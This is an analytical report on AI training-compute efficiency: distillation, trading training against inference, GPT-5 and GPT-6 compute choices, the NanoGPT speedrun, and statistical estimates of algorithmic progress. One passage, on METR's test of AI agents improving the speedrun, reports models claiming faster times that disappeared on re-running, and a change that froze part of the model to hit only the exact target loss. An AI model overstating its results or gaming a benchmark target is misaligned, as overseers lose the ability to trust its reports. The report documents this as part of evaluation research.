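Developers do train this way. Meta trained its Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens and its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion, or more than 200 tokens per parameter for the 70-billion-parameter version. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes models trained far above Chinchilla's ratio as deliberately over-trained to make them cheap to run. Meta paid for all of the training, but because it published the parameters, much of the saving went to other companies that ran the models.

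Over-training also makes progress harder to measure. If a model as capable as Chinchilla now costs half as much per token, someone who sees only prices might credit a better method. In the example, the method is the same, and the developer achieved the lower price by using 30% more training compute.

### Distillation

A developer can also improve a small model by distillation, which means training it on a large model's answers, often with the reasoning included. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* distinguishes inference that serves users' requests from inference that produces training data. In distillation, the developer pays once to run the large model to produce training data, and users then get some of the benefit at the small model's price.

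In distillation, generating the training text with a large model can take more compute than training the small model on it. Generating a token takes 2 operations for each parameter of the large model, and training on it takes 6 for each parameter of the small one, so generation takes more compute whenever the large model is more than three times the size of the small one. If a 70-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens for a 7-billion-parameter one, generation takes 1.4 × 10^23 operations and training takes 0.4 × 10^23. Each token that the small model then serves in place of the large one saves 126 billion operations, so distillation saves as much compute as it used after about 1.4 trillion tokens. As Epoch AI points out, counts of a model's training compute often leave out the generation step, and so understate the compute used to create distilled models.

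All this assumes that the small model is a good enough replacement. By the Chinchilla formula, no 7-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text could match Chinchilla's loss. A distilled model may still match its teacher on the tasks its training covered, and benchmarks tend to test just those tasks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. It also says that some models are probably too small to have strong general ability as agents, however they are distilled.

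Distillation can make a model worth training even if it is never sold. In 2024 Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus, $15 for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $4 for the small Claude 3.5 Haiku. It had also announced Claude 3.5 Opus but didn't release it. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relays a report by the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished the model and used it to generate training data for Sonnet and to judge Sonnet's answers. Bloomberg and The Information reported instead that large training runs at the leading laboratories had produced disappointing results. According to Understanding AI, both accounts are probably true. If the large model had been dramatically better, Anthropic could have sold it at a high price, as OpenAI was already doing with a $200-a-month subscription.

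A company can distil a teacher model that another company paid to train. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. Distillation is only one of the ways they follow; they also use published ideas, methods that others have already proved, and stolen secrets. Because others can distil its models, the leader has reason to expect a large training run to be worth less to it than to the industry as a whole.

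### Reasoning and the rate of exchange

Reasoning shifts cost the other way, from training to use. A model that writes ten times as many tokens before answering costs about ten times as much per answer, but it may match a model that was much more expensive to train. Before reasoning models existed, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated how much training compute could be traded for inference compute with several techniques while keeping performance constant.

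| Technique | Saves up to | Costs about |
|---|---|---|
| Train a smaller model on more text | 5× in inference | 16× in training |
| Prune a trained model (remove its least important parameters and retrain) | 10× in inference | 10× in training |
| Search more moves ahead in the board game Hex | 40× in training | 40× in inference |
| Make many attempts, where checking them is expensive | 10× in training | 28× in inference |
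| Make many attempts, where checking them is cheap | 1,000× in training | 1,000,000× in inference |

The last row applies to problems like writing a program that must pass automatic tests, where a computer can discard any number of failed attempts. The evidence for pruning came from vision models. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expected each technique to cut either training or inference compute by about a factor of ten, while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. They thought combining techniques might save a factor of 100 to 1,000.

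MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* later checked this against scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. To reach 70%, models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens, while the others needed 111,300. MIRI calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but a factor of 14 is closer to 1.2. The difference in inference compute is probably smaller still, because a model with less training compute usually has fewer parameters and so uses less compute per token.

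Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* simplifies the rule to an even exchange, in which a tenth of the training compute always means ten times the compute per use. Training compute multiplied by compute per use is then a constant, K. If training takes C operations and customers use the model U times, the total is

C + U × K/C

This sum is lowest when the two terms are equal, at C = √(U × K), so the developer should spend as much on training as on all later use. If use grows a hundredfold, the best training budget grows tenfold and each use takes a tenth of the compute. A larger market can therefore make AI cheaper to use even without better methods. Over-training alone has a weaker effect. In the earlier table, serving 360 trillion tokens instead of 9 trillion justifies four times the training compute but only halves the compute per token.

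Under an even exchange between training and inference compute, returns to scale also increase. Epoch AI gives the example of a developer that uses 10^26 operations for training and 10^26 for inference. It can double its output at the same ability by doubling either one. If it doubles both, it gets four times the output for twice the compute. The cost per unit of output at a given ability therefore falls as the business grows. The exchange works only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, after which these returns also diminish.

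A developer can spread the cost of training over many users, but not the cost of reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that progress now depends on reasoning. In charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning model o1, using 100 times more compute per answer raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At those rates, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference.

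In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI accepts that long reasoning is expensive at first but doubts that it stays expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI also puts little weight on the factor of 10,000, which seems right to me, since that figure rests on a few points from a chart with no numbers on its compute axis. Still, a company at the frontier pays the full price for tasks that models have only just become able to do, because the reasoning they need gets cheaper only later.

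### Why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute

OpenAI staff have said that each whole number in the GPT series stood for about 100 times more compute, as Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, records. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was a large step along that path. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. It was a disappointment. Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

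GPT-5 followed in August with a smaller training run, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to the relative cost of pretraining and the later stages of training. In Epoch AI's illustrative figures, which reflect a typical split at the time, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further. Tripling the pretraining would have added $400 million, while tripling the rest would have added only $4 million. Epoch AI judges that, with the new methods behind reasoning models, the extra $4 million was at least as useful as the extra $400 million. It estimates that these methods could replace about nine-tenths of pretraining, so $22 million would buy what had cost $202 million. The estimate is rough and varies by benchmark.

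That explains why OpenAI shifted its spending, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long, because reinforcement learning is slow and expensive on a large model, and OpenAI would have needed many trial runs and more good tasks than it had. Meanwhile, Anthropic was winning customers with better coding models.

Chips were short too. Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025. Under the old pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pretraining, which he estimated would tie up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. The company needed them to serve users and run experiments.

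Lower running costs are another obvious motive, given how many people use ChatGPT. Epoch AI is unsure how much they mattered, since OpenAI could also have cut them by distilling a larger model. But OpenAI would have had to finish training the larger model first, which would have taken longer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) also describes a system that switches between answering quickly and thinking for longer, which reduces the cost of answering easy questions.

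OpenAI probably didn't spend less on developing GPT-5 overall. According to Epoch AI's figures, which are based on reported projections, its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The final training run became cheaper partly because OpenAI spent more on research into how to train.

### What happened with GPT-6

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. The cheap gains from the later stages of training could not last, because by one estimate developers were scaling up those stages tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million in the example would grow to $200 million in eight months, and tripling it would then cost as much as tripling pretraining.

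The prediction appears to have been correct. 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company trained GPT-6 on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, its first training run at that scale. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says the run lasted 90 to 120 days and estimates that it cost $500 million to $1 billion. Each Grace Blackwell chip performs about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100. If OpenAI used both kinds equally well, GPT-6 Astra took between 1.4 and 8 times as much compute as GPT-4.5. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, the run took around 10^27 operations, roughly what GPT-5 would have needed to follow the old pattern.

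OpenAI also returned to improving pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates from the company's figures that its pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute. None of this shows how OpenAI split GPT-6's compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, so Epoch AI may have been right about the total for the wrong reason.

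Not every leading developer returned to very large training runs. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to figures from Kaplan that IT之家 reported. That is less than the estimates above for GPT-4.5.

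## Controlled experiments: which changes made training more efficient, and what they cost to find

One way to find out which methods make training more efficient is to take a modern model, put an old part back in, and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this for several of the main inventions in language modelling. They wanted to explain an earlier statistical study's estimate that training efficiency had improved about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

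### Putting the old parts back

Gundlach and colleagues started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and swapped one component at a time. The largest saving, a factor of 1.87, came from normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range and works better before each layer's main calculation than after it. Replacing an older optimizer (the rule that turns errors into parameter changes) with AdamW saved a factor of 1.67. A newer way of encoding each token's position in the text saved a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function saved a factor of 1.17. Changing how the learning rate falls during training made a difference of less than 5%.

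These savings overlap. When the team put four old components back at once, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, rather than the 3.55 times predicted by multiplying the separate results. They suggest that an old component may work worse alongside modern ones that don't suit it, just as a Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T. Testing inventions one at a time and multiplying the results therefore overstates their combined savings.

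Before the transformer, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read a text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. Going from an LSTM to a modern transformer made training more efficient by a factor of only 7.9 at this scale. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture of experts (a design in which each token passes through only part of the network) brings the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

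### Savings that grow with scale

The missing factor may come from changes that save more as models get larger. In the scaling law, loss = floor + a × compute^(−b), a constant saving lowers a but doesn't change b. With b at about 0.09, halving the compute needed for any given loss lowers a by 6%. This shifts the line sideways on logarithmic axes, so developers of any size save half their compute. A higher b makes the line steeper, so the fraction saved grows with the amount of compute a developer uses.

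To look for such changes, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The exponent relating reducible loss to compute was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a transformer with old components, and 0.093 for a modern one. Halving the reducible loss takes about 31,000 times as much compute for the LSTM and about 2,400 times as much for the older transformer, so each halving multiplies the older transformer's advantage by about 13. The fitted curves for these two designs give the following savings.

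| Compute used by the older transformer | Compute an LSTM needs for the same loss | Saving from the transformer | Saving from a change worth a constant 2× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 14× | 2× |
| 10^18 | 6.2 × 10^19 | 62× | 2× |
| 10^20 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 280× | 2× |
| 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1,300× | 2× |

A developer that trains with 10^22 operations thus benefits much more from the same paper about transformers than one that trains with 10^18, because the factor by which it saves compute is about 20 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods brought perhaps a 20-fold gain in total for a developer that stayed at 10^16 operations throughout, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would have brought in ten years. This undermines the assumption in *Meek Models* that methods improve equally fast for small and large developers. If methods improve more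 slowly for the small developer, it falls further behind before it starts to catch up.

The switch from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's also saves more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. They used the original Chinchilla constants; with the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the factor is about 2.4. Using the lower factor would attribute more of the total gain to the transformer but leave the total unchanged, because the total is calculated from curves for models that already follow Chinchilla's rule.

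At that scale, they attribute a factor of 352 to the transformer, 3.7 to Chinchilla's rule, and 2.6 to all the constant savings combined. The product is about 3,360, which is well short of 22,000 but much closer to it than 76 is.

The total is very uncertain. By the usual rule of thumb, their largest transformer took about 2 × 10^17 operations to train, so the extrapolation covers a more than 60,000-fold increase in compute. Changing the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, gave totals from 485 to 35,860. Their first version put the total at 6,930, according to a passage quoted in *We run out of data in 2028-2031*. More careful tuning of the LSTMs could also narrow the gap. The growth itself is better supported because it appears within the experiments, where the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM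 rose from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one.

Some of the supposedly constant savings may also grow with scale. Taken literally, the small difference between 0.089 and 0.093 would double the benefit of the newer components between the scale of the experiments and that of 2023. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a stronger case that the saving from mixture of experts grows, though Gundlach and colleagues count it as a constant factor of 2. It cites one study that found a 7-fold saving at 10^22 operations and another that found a 20-fold saving at 10^20. The sizes differ, but the saving grows with compute in both studies.

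The yearly rate of progress therefore depends on which model is the baseline. Suppose a developer adopts the transformer, invents nothing further, and trains with about four times as much compute every year. Its efficiency rises by about 60% a year relative to an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all relative to its own earlier transformers. In the theory earlier in this report, efficiency, K, doesn't depend on how much compute a developer buys. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, K rose partly because developers bought more compute, so a freeze on spending would have slowed the growth of both compute and efficiency.

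### Better text or better models

Patel and Han (2026) tested the effect of training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, they trained small models on combinations of openly published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss is not comparable between models trained on different texts. For models trained with 10^19 operations, the newer recipes reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 and the newer text by a factor of 12.

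Patel and Han also report that recipes and data together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That is less than the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two separate figures would give, because the two kinds of gain overlap, much as those from the transformer's components did.

The advantage of data may not last at larger scale. Careful selection helps a small model because its capacity is limited, but a large model needs a great deal of text and can tolerate mediocre quality. Patel and Han also point out that much research on model design went into making very large training runs possible, a benefit that experiments with small models don't measure.

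### The NanoGPT speedrun

Laboratory comparisons can measure how much an invention saves, but they don't record the effort it took to find. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, comes closer to doing so. Competitors race to train a language model with about 124 million parameters on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on a fixed set of web text reaches 3.28. According to the rules copied in ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, they may change almost anything except the text. The first entry, in May 2024, took 45 minutes. By April 2026, after 82 records, the time had fallen to under a minute and a half.

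| Date | Change | Time before | Time after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Better learning rate and newer position encoding | 45 min | 31.4 min | 30% |
| October 2024 | New optimizer, Muon | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | 21% |
| October 2024 | Newer version of the PyTorch software | 13.1 min | 12.0 min | 8% |
| November 2024 | FlexAttention, a library for efficient attention | 7.2 min | 5.0 min | 30% |
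| January 2025 | Lower cap on the model's output scores | 3.57 min | 3.4 min | 5% |
| May 2026 | Adjustable correction to attention | 81.8 s | 81.2 s | 0.7% |

Muon, an optimizer, is the contest's best-known invention. An optimizer computes a table of changes for each table of parameters, and a few directions dominate most of these tables of changes. Muon rescales the changes so that all directions have roughly the same strength. The model then needs two-thirds as many tokens to learn the same amount, and the extra arithmetic adds less than 2% to the running time.

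*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, by a leading contributor, describes later improvements. Some parts of the model did little except look up the previous token, so the contributor mixed a small amount of each token into the next one, which takes much less computation and saved about 1.5 seconds. Showing the model only the beginnings of documents saved about 3 seconds, since it no longer had to guess what a passage from the middle was about. Another competitor saved a second by computing only half of a symmetric matrix product and copying the rest. The program also ran faster with 56 or 72 of a certain kind of parameter than with 64, apparently because of how the chips read their memory, but this trick would probably not help anyone else.

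Most of the speedup came from doing less arithmetic. By early 2025 the fastest run was 15 times as fast as the first and used 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach estimates that everything else, such as using the chips more fully, contributed only a factor of about 1.1 over the whole contest. The first entry already ran on well-optimised software, which left little room for such gains. Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that gains from using chips more fully always reach a ceiling, because utilisation can't exceed 100%.

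The contest's 30-fold gain in two years looks much faster than any estimate for the industry because the competitors began with an old-fashioned model and could borrow years of published research. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sorted the first 77 records by the origin of their ideas. Techniques taken directly from elsewhere made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work made it a further 3.0 times faster, and new inventions a further 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. To account for the earlier research, Gundlach spreads the gain over the seven years since OpenAI trained GPT-2, the model that the contest imitates, and gets about 1.6-fold a year.

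### The price of one per cent

In a second study, METR (2026) estimated how much human work the records had taken. Two competitors who had set 25 of them recalled spending 142 hours on six, mostly on ideas that failed. Those six together cut training time by 9.8%. METR also had an AI model estimate the work behind every record from the code and the discussion, then scaled its estimates up by 58% to match what the competitors remembered. By this estimate, records since January 2025 took about 16 hours of work for each 1% cut in training time, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

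The contest gives an unusually direct measure of what efficiency costs. Halving the training time takes 69 successive cuts of 1%, or about 1,100 hours of work worth $170,000. METR estimates that the whole contest took 1,650 hours of human work, worth about $250,000. That leaves out the research that competitors borrowed and the time they spent thinking and chatting between records, which one competitor put at about 500 hours in a year, so the cost is understated. Compute adds little, since the two competitors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips in total.

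The cost of each 1% saved did jump once, after about the nineteenth record in January 2025. Until then it was only around $200, because the savings came mostly from other people's research, whose cost the estimate excludes. The AI model estimated that a borrowed idea takes about two hours of work per 1% saved, and an original one about eight times as long. Much of the 12-fold rise therefore came from competitors having to develop their own ideas once they had used up the ones they could borrow.

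Since then the price has stayed about the same, although the training time has fallen by another 57%. METR found this surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range. The competitors' explanation is that good ideas are getting harder to find, but their tools and intuition have improved enough to compensate.

The evidence is too thin to rule out a moderate rise in the work needed for each 1% gain. Across the six records that the competitors described, that work ranged from about 4 hours to more than 50. The AI model estimated that one record took around 7 hours, while the record's creator remembered 40. With errors of that size, METR could have missed a doubling in the work per 1%.

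*modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three students set the May 2026 record in the table, an example of a late gain. They tried a couple of dozen changes, most of which made things worse. The one that worked removes from each token's attention output the part that repeats information the model already has about that token, and lets the model learn how much to remove. The lower loss let them stop training 30 steps earlier, which saved 1.6 seconds, but the extra arithmetic added back about two-thirds of that. Replacing an existing component was much harder than adding one, since competitors had been tuning the existing ones for months.

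### AI agents on the same task

METR wanted to use the cost of human improvements as a benchmark for AI agents. It defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the human on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each for chips and model use, and had them work on improving the March 2026 record on their own for five days.

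GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 reported faster times, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the runs. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 found a real improvement of about 1%, for a horizon of $2,300, and Opus 4.8 found one of about 1.5%, for a horizon of $3,300. If Opus 4.8 used its full budget, its improvement cost about $6,700 per 1%, well above what it cost humans. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better set-up would have wasted less.

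The horizons depend heavily on how much people would have to spend to find a 1% saving. At $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would drop to $120, and at $10,000 it would rise to $14,400. The horizons also count some improvements of doubtful value. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change froze part of the model just before it reached the target loss, which helps only with that exact target.

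Newer models do better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that METR did not test Fable 5 or Opus 5. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* tested both on a version of the contest that covers only the optimizer and counts training steps. Opus 4.8 got down to 3,018 steps, Opus 5 to 2,920 and Fable 5 to 2,726. In the main contest, Wang (2026) reported in June that an AI system from the company Recursive had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. At METR's rate, that 3% improvement would have cost about $7,400 in human work. Whether AI has made efficiency gains cheaper to find depends on how much the system cost to run.

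### From a small model to a large one

The savings are worth almost nothing within the contest. The fastest run costs about 60 cents at Gundlach's price of $3.44 an hour for an H100, so someone who paid METR's price of $2,500 to shorten it by 1% would have to repeat it about 400,000 times to recover the money. The same 1% saving would pay for itself once a developer applied it to $250,000 worth of training, and on a $500 million run, the low estimate for GPT-6 Astra, it would be worth $5 million.

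Some savings are lost when the methods are applied to larger models. In October 2024, when the contest's methods were between three and four times as fast as the original, its founder, Keller Jordan, used them to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model matched the largest GPT-2 on one benchmark for $233, compared with $576 for the older method, a 2.5-fold saving. Jordan expects some of the methods to fail at larger scale, including the cap on output scores. But the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 have already adopted Muon.

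Large laboratories also pay more to find out whether an idea works. A speedrun competitor gets an answer in minutes, but METR notes that a method's effect on a frontier model may become clear only after millions of dollars of training. The laboratories publish few of their methods, and the speedrun contributor quoted above assumes that they are well ahead of the contest. Nobody outside the laboratories knows what they pay to find a 1% saving. Even if they paid $2.5 million, a thousand times METR's figure, the saving on a single $500 million run would be $5 million, twice what they spent.

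## Statistical studies: the training compute a given ability needs

Anyone can test the models that the leading laboratories release. Researchers can use these models' release dates, performance and approximate training compute to estimate how fast methods are improving, without knowing what the methods are.

Suppose a model trained with 10^24 operations scores 60% on some test, and a year later another model gets the same score with 2.5 × 10^23. The compute needed for that score has fallen fourfold. Such pairs are rare because most new models use better methods and more compute than older ones and also score higher, so researchers have to work out how much of the improvement came from each.

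### Language models from 2012 to 2023

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for more than 400 language models on three standard collections of text and had enough information to use 231 of them. They started from the Chinchilla formula and let both parameters and data become more productive every year:

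L = A/(N × e^(gt))^α + B/(D × e^(ht))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the rates at which methods get better at using parameters and data, respectively. A model from year t has the same loss as a model from the reference date with e^(gt) times as many parameters and e^(ht) times as much text. Because compute is about 6ND, the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^(g+h) every year. The formula doesn't include a minimum loss because the data were too noisy to estimate one.

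They tried about 90 variants and favoured those that best predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred variant, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 6.1 months. The median halving time across variants is 7.5 months, or about a threefold reduction a year, with a 95% range of 1.7 to 22.5 months (about 130-fold to 1.4-fold a year).

The 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues set out to explain with experiments is extrapolated from this rate. If the compute needed halves every 7.5 months, it halves 14.4 times in the nine years from 2014 to 2023, which is a gain of about 22,000-fold. The data contain no gain of even 10,000-fold, probably because nobody in 2014 trained a model large enough for the comparison. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so Ho and colleagues attribute more of the improvement to compute than to methods.

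In their formula, a better method also saves the same share of compute at every scale. They tested versions in which the exponents change over time, and these predicted the held-out models about equally well, so the historical data don't show whether savings grow with scale. For the transformer, the statistical estimate of the saving barely changes with scale, from 8.4-fold at 10^22 operations to 9.6-fold at 10^25. But Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolating from their experiments, put it at 352-fold near 10^22 operations.

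Another problem is that the formula makes efficiency depend only on the date, as if all developers had equally good methods in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this can distort the result. Developers choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. If those with better methods use less data, some models will do surprisingly well on little data, so the regression will underestimate how useful data is and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If developers with better methods use more data, it will attribute too little. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year could come out as 93% in the first case or 16.5% in the second.

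Whitfill suspects that the 2024 study overestimates the rate of progress. Experiments put the data exponent β at about 0.37, but the study estimates it at about 0.04. The study divides the effect of time by this exponent to get the exponential rate of progress, so its rate could be nine times too high. Correcting for that would reduce a threefold yearly gain to about 13% a year.

Part of this gap probably has little effect on the estimated halving time. Leaving out the floor lowers a fitted exponent, as Pearce and Song's simulation of Kaplan's results showed. But it lowers the estimated effect of time in the same proportion, so the ratio between them stays about the same. Consistent with this, Ho and colleagues found that including a floor made little difference to the halving time. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass and notes that the two exponents could differ for many reasons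 besides selection.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Benchmarks capture the gains from reinforcement learning and reasoning that pretraining loss misses, but each is useful only for a while, because it can't distinguish between models that all score zero or all get everything right.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They give every model an ability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, and assume that

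score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability around that point. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models, without using release dates or compute. Scores from models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark establish the difference in difficulty between the two, which makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

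A shifted or stretched scale would fit the scores equally well, so the team fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts that they score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On a hypothetical harder benchmark with difficulty 2.5 and slope 3, it would predict 6% and 61%.

Epoch AI maintains a version of this scale, in different units, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single number inevitably leaves out some of a model's specialisation. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a benchmark of software tasks than its overall ability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that involves images.

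The ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year. To separate the effects of compute and methods, Ho and colleagues assume that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute and b measures the quality of the methods and data. They estimate k from families of models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes. Meta's Llama models provided three such families, with an average k of 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to ability. Next they subtracted k × ln(F) from the ability of each frontier model. What was left, b, rose by 0.297 a year. Achieving the same rise with compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168) times as much of it, or about six times. Better methods and data therefore reduced the compute needed for a given ability about sixfold a year.

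The result depends heavily on which Llama family supplies k.

| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2–10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1–10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7–50× |

A low k means that extra compute adds little ability. This raises the estimate because better methods must then account for more of the improvement, and replacing them would take more compute. The team doubts the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to drop it. Each family also has only four models. Meta trained all its Llama 2 models on the same amount of text, so that family shows the gain from a larger model rather than from dividing extra compute well between model size and data.

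Other ways of analyzing the same data give different rates. Estimating k from all the models at once gives only 2.7-fold a year. This is probably too low, because larger models also tend to be newer, so this approach attributes gains from their better methods to compute. A regression that includes the release date gives 20-fold. Following the models with the best methods, instead of the most capable ones, gives 9-fold.

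All these estimates assume that better methods raise b and leave k unchanged, so they help equally at every scale. Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same assumption when it uses Epoch AI's index to estimate how much ability improves with better methods, and recommends replacing the assumption with efficiency estimates at several scales.

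### Catching up

A developer that only wants to match an existing model can save more compute than one trying to build the best model yet. Suppose that methods improve threefold a year, and that a leading developer uses 10^25 operations to train the first model to reach some score. Because it is in a hurry, it uses twice as much compute as the best methods of the day require. A year later, better methods have reduced the compute needed for that score from 5 × 10^24 operations to about 1.7 × 10^24. A follower can also train on answers from the leader's model, which might reduce that by another factor of three, to about 5.6 × 10^23 operations, 18 times fewer than the leader used. A developer trying to go beyond the leader's model has no stronger model to learn from, and may gain only the threefold saving from better methods.

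MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures this catch-up efficiency on models from 2023 to 2025, using an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of score levels, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line. It falls nearly 60-fold a year, or by half every two months, on an average that gives more weight to the levels with better data.

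The lines for individual levels fall by anywhere from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, so both figures are very imprecise. The MIRI author's overall estimate, which also draws on other studies, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

A critic objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with very large amounts of compute. Matching such a model with less compute is weak evidence of how fast good methods improve. But when the author removed both models, the median stayed at 16-fold and the average fell only to 44-fold, and the critic accepted that they were not the main cause of the result.

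The problem still affects individual score levels. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach a score of 45. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with what appears to be around a tenth of the compute, but methods had not improved tenfold in that week. In a similar case from the Rosetta Stone paper, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar ability and about a fifth of the training compute. As a yearly rate, that would be a gain of more than 200-million-fold. The critic's suggestion of separate rates for catching up with wasteful models and with efficient ones therefore makes sense, although there are hardly enough models to estimate either.

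The author and the critic disagreed less about the future. The author expected that within a year a developer could match the score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model from September 2025, with a twentieth of its training compute. The critic forecast about a thirteenth.

### Estimates from 2026

A larger data set shows the same difference between general progress and catching up. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) relate the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models to their training compute, release period and developer. Improvements shared across developers reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. This is about 3.5-fold a year, measured between the midpoints of the two periods.

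The least compute any model needed to reach a fixed low score fell much faster. It fell 50-fold among ten major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included. Over the 2.2 years from January 2023 to the end of the data, that averages roughly 6-fold and 60-fold a year.

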